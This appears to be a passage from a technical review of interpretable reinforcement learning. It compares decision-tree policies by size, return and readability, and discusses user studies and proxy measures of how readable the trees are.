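Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPAYNT's trees with exact copies of an optimal policy made by dtControl. On a consensus protocol, a tree with 10 tests achieved 93% of the optimal performance. The exact copy was about 38 times larger. On their largest models, where they searched up to depth 4, the exchange between size and return varied a great deal:

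| Model | Tests in the exact copy | Tests in dtPAYNT's tree | Normalised return of dtPAYNT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilising protocol, 20 processes | 393,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | 1,258 | 0 | 1.00 |
| FireWire, first version | 12 | 14 | 1.00 |
| FireWire, second version | 12 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |

On the second FireWire model, the exact copy has only 12 tests, and few users would accept a 15% loss for a tree with four fewer. For Pac-Man, the smaller tree loses 24%, but the exact copy has 144 tests, which hardly anyone could keep in mind. A shallower tree can also have more tests. On the first FireWire model, dtPAYNT's tree has more tests than the exact copy, although its depth is 4 and the copy's is 7.

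Shrinking a large tree piece by piece usually preserves more of the return, but the result may still be too large to read. The method removed about 90% of the tree's tests for the shared communication channel. On a larger version of the consensus protocol, dtPAYNT spent an hour on 54 subtrees and replaced 37 of them. The return stayed at 0.99, but 452 of the original 841 tests remained.

dtControl2+ε produces some of the smallest trees. Kinská and colleagues call a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, which is the size of a full depth-3 tree. Of their 38 models, 15 had such a tree with no loss allowed, 28 with a loss of up to 0.000001, and 30 with a loss of up to 0.01. The jump from 15 to 28 may be partly technical, because numerical instability prevented the tool from handling some models when it allowed no loss at all.

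One of these models has two stations that share a communication channel and should deliver their messages as quickly as possible. dtControl needed 125 nodes to copy the policy. With a loss of 0.000001, five nodes were enough:

- If station 1 is idle or transmitting and there is no collision, let it finish.
- If station 1 is idle or transmitting and there is a collision, trigger collision detection.
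- Otherwise, let station 2 finish.

With a loss of 0.01, the tree shrinks to three nodes and no longer includes the rule about collisions, so someone reading it wouldn't learn that the system handles collisions at all.

Tree sizes from different tools are not directly comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues count only tests, while Kinská and colleagues count tests and leaves. dtControl2+ε can also use conditions from the model's source code as tests, and one such condition may replace several simple threshold tests.

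### Why a single leaf can be enough

At a loss of 0.01, Kinská and colleagues obtained trees with a single leaf for 18 of the 38 models. The reduction is impressive, but it also suggests that many of these models contain few decisions that matter.

Every policy succeeds in the self-stabilising protocol, so the choice of action doesn't matter, yet dtControl's tree for ten processes has 1,317 nodes and dtNESt's has 719. In the mutual exclusion protocol, one fixed action for process 1 is enough.

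The allowed loss alone can also produce a one-leaf tree, because ε is an absolute amount. If the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.008, a policy that never reaches it is within 0.01 of the optimum. dtControl2+ε's pruning returns a trivial tree here. For rare events, the user would need a much smaller ε.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal one-leaf trees for versions of both protocols, as the table above shows, and noted that simple randomisation is enough for several other models in the same collection. Kinská and colleagues later described the finding that a single action is enough as previously unobserved.

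Models like these are useful for testing whether a tool can discard irrelevant detail. They are poor evidence that small trees generally lose little return, because a size limit can't reduce the return when all policies are equally good. Comparing the optimal policy with a random one would identify the extreme cases. If their returns are equal, the normalised return is undefined, because it divides by their difference.

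### Studies with human readers

A small tree that loses little return is still only worthwhile if people can use it. Participants in three studies saw a tree policy and had to say which action it would take in a given state, which directly tests simulatability.

The earliest, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had 15 participants. Each participant predicted the actions of three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a sequence of if-then rules) and a very simple neural network. They then rated how interpretable and usable each policy was. The study tested the hypotheses that tree-like policies are easier to interpret and quicker to use than networks. With 15 people, it could reliably detect only large differences.

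*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared a tree, a computer program and two versions of a text description in a study of 231 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately with the tree, but they preferred to use the text.

The average doesn't show how results differed with experience of computer science. People with little experience scored 2.16 points higher on prediction with the modified text than with the tree (standard error 0.61), and 1.44 points higher than with the program. More experienced participants leaned towards trees and programs. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

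This result matters for a rule that hospital staff have to apply, since most nurses are not programmers. It suggests that the tree diagram popular with researchers may be the wrong format for many of the people who would use the policy. Small trees still have an advantage, because a tree with three tests is easy to write out as a few sentences, while a tree with 100 tests would make a very long text.

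In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) described a study in which 50 participants had to work out what a tree policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man would do. Each person completed four trials and then rated how much they trusted the tree. The researchers also recorded accuracy and response time. They used only one tree and no other kind of model, so the study can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than the alternatives.

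These designs compare formats or test a single tree, and none systematically varies the tree's size. An experiment could give people trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests for the same problem to find the size at which they begin to make mistakes. Without such an experiment, limits like depth 3 or 15 nodes are conventions.

### Following a rule without knowing what it means

The Ms. Pac-Man tree is a good example of what a prediction task can miss. Its inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. Qian and colleagues walk through one decision as follows:

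1. F13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so go right.
2. F7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, so go left.
3. F11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so go left and take action 7.

Anyone who can compare decimals can get this right, but the tree doesn't show whether F13 describes a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit. A participant could score 100% without learning anything about how the policy plays. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave naming the features to future work. They point out that their policies for landing a spacecraft, which use physical quantities such as speed and angle, don't have this problem.

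Trees that rely on random fallback actions raise a similar difficulty. In the mutual exclusion protocol, choosing at random when the fixed action is unavailable is harmless because every reachable state has value 1. That fact comes from solving the MDP and isn't shown in the tree.

The same is true of the reasons for any other action. In the three-state example, the best depth-1 policy is "always take A". A reader can follow it without learning that state 3 is worth 10 or that a second test would make that reward reachable.

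### Reading the tiger's tree

Clear features don't guarantee a correct explanation either. Xiong and colleagues' eight-leaf tree for the tiger-and-antelope problem tests only the two animals' coordinates on a 5 × 5 grid.

When the antelope is away from the left wall and below the top row, the tiger follows what Xiong and colleagues describe as a pursuit strategy that moves it towards its prey. But the tiger's direction depends only on its own height. It moves up in the bottom two rows and down in the other three.

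Suppose the tiger is in the second row from the bottom and the antelope is directly below it. The tiger moves up, away from the antelope. In the third row, the rule sends it back down. As long as the antelope stays in this part of the grid, the tiger moves back and forth between the second and third rows, never sideways. A better explanation is probably that the tiger patrols the middle and waits for the antelope to wander into its path.

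A person could apply this tree correctly in seconds, but explaining it requires working out where its rules lead over several moves, which no single path from root to leaf shows. The method's own designers misread this tree, even though it was small. Checking that the antelope is above a certain line and the tiger is below it would take one test of each animal's vertical position, which leaves few tests for anything else in a depth-3 tree.

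Small trees still make some errors easy to spot. In Marton and colleagues' lava maze, a reader could see that the policy never tested where the goal was. To notice this, the reader only has to list the features in the tree, which is much easier than correctly explaining why the policy succeeds.

### Measuring readability without readers

Most papers on tree policies report tree size instead of testing whether people can follow the trees. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures time per action and memory as substitutes for such tests, on about 40,000 policies that include trees, linear formulas and neural networks. It first rewrites every policy as a plain Python program in which each calculation appears separately.

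Without the rewriting, the software hid differences in size, so policies of the same type scored almost the same even when one was much larger than another. With it, trees were faster than neural networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between return and readability was a small network on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong.

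The paper supports its measurements by showing that they agree with the user studies it cites. This agreement is some evidence that the measurements rank types of model sensibly, but it doesn't show that people will understand the faster or smaller of two trees better.

Neither measurement depends on what the features mean. A test on F13 takes as long as a test on the tiger's height. If someone replaced "F13" with "distance to the nearest ghost", the program would be much easier to understand, but its text would take more bytes. The measurements also can't detect whether a reader has the wrong explanation for a rule.

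Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure trees by their number of leaves. They train trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural networks, then remove the branches that the policy uses least and check the return after each pruning step. On the cart-pole problem, this reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

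On a lunar lander with continuous controls, the return didn't fall steadily as the tree shrank:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves had a higher average return than the one with 116, although returns vary so much that some of the difference may be chance. The larger tree's lower return reflects the particular trees that pruning happened to produce, not its size limit, because any policy that fits into 32 leaves also fits into 116.

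Ringer and Tokic warn that a tree's leaf count may not reflect how well people understand it, and they call for user studies. They add that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its features are clearer, in which case leaf counts would rank the two in the wrong order.
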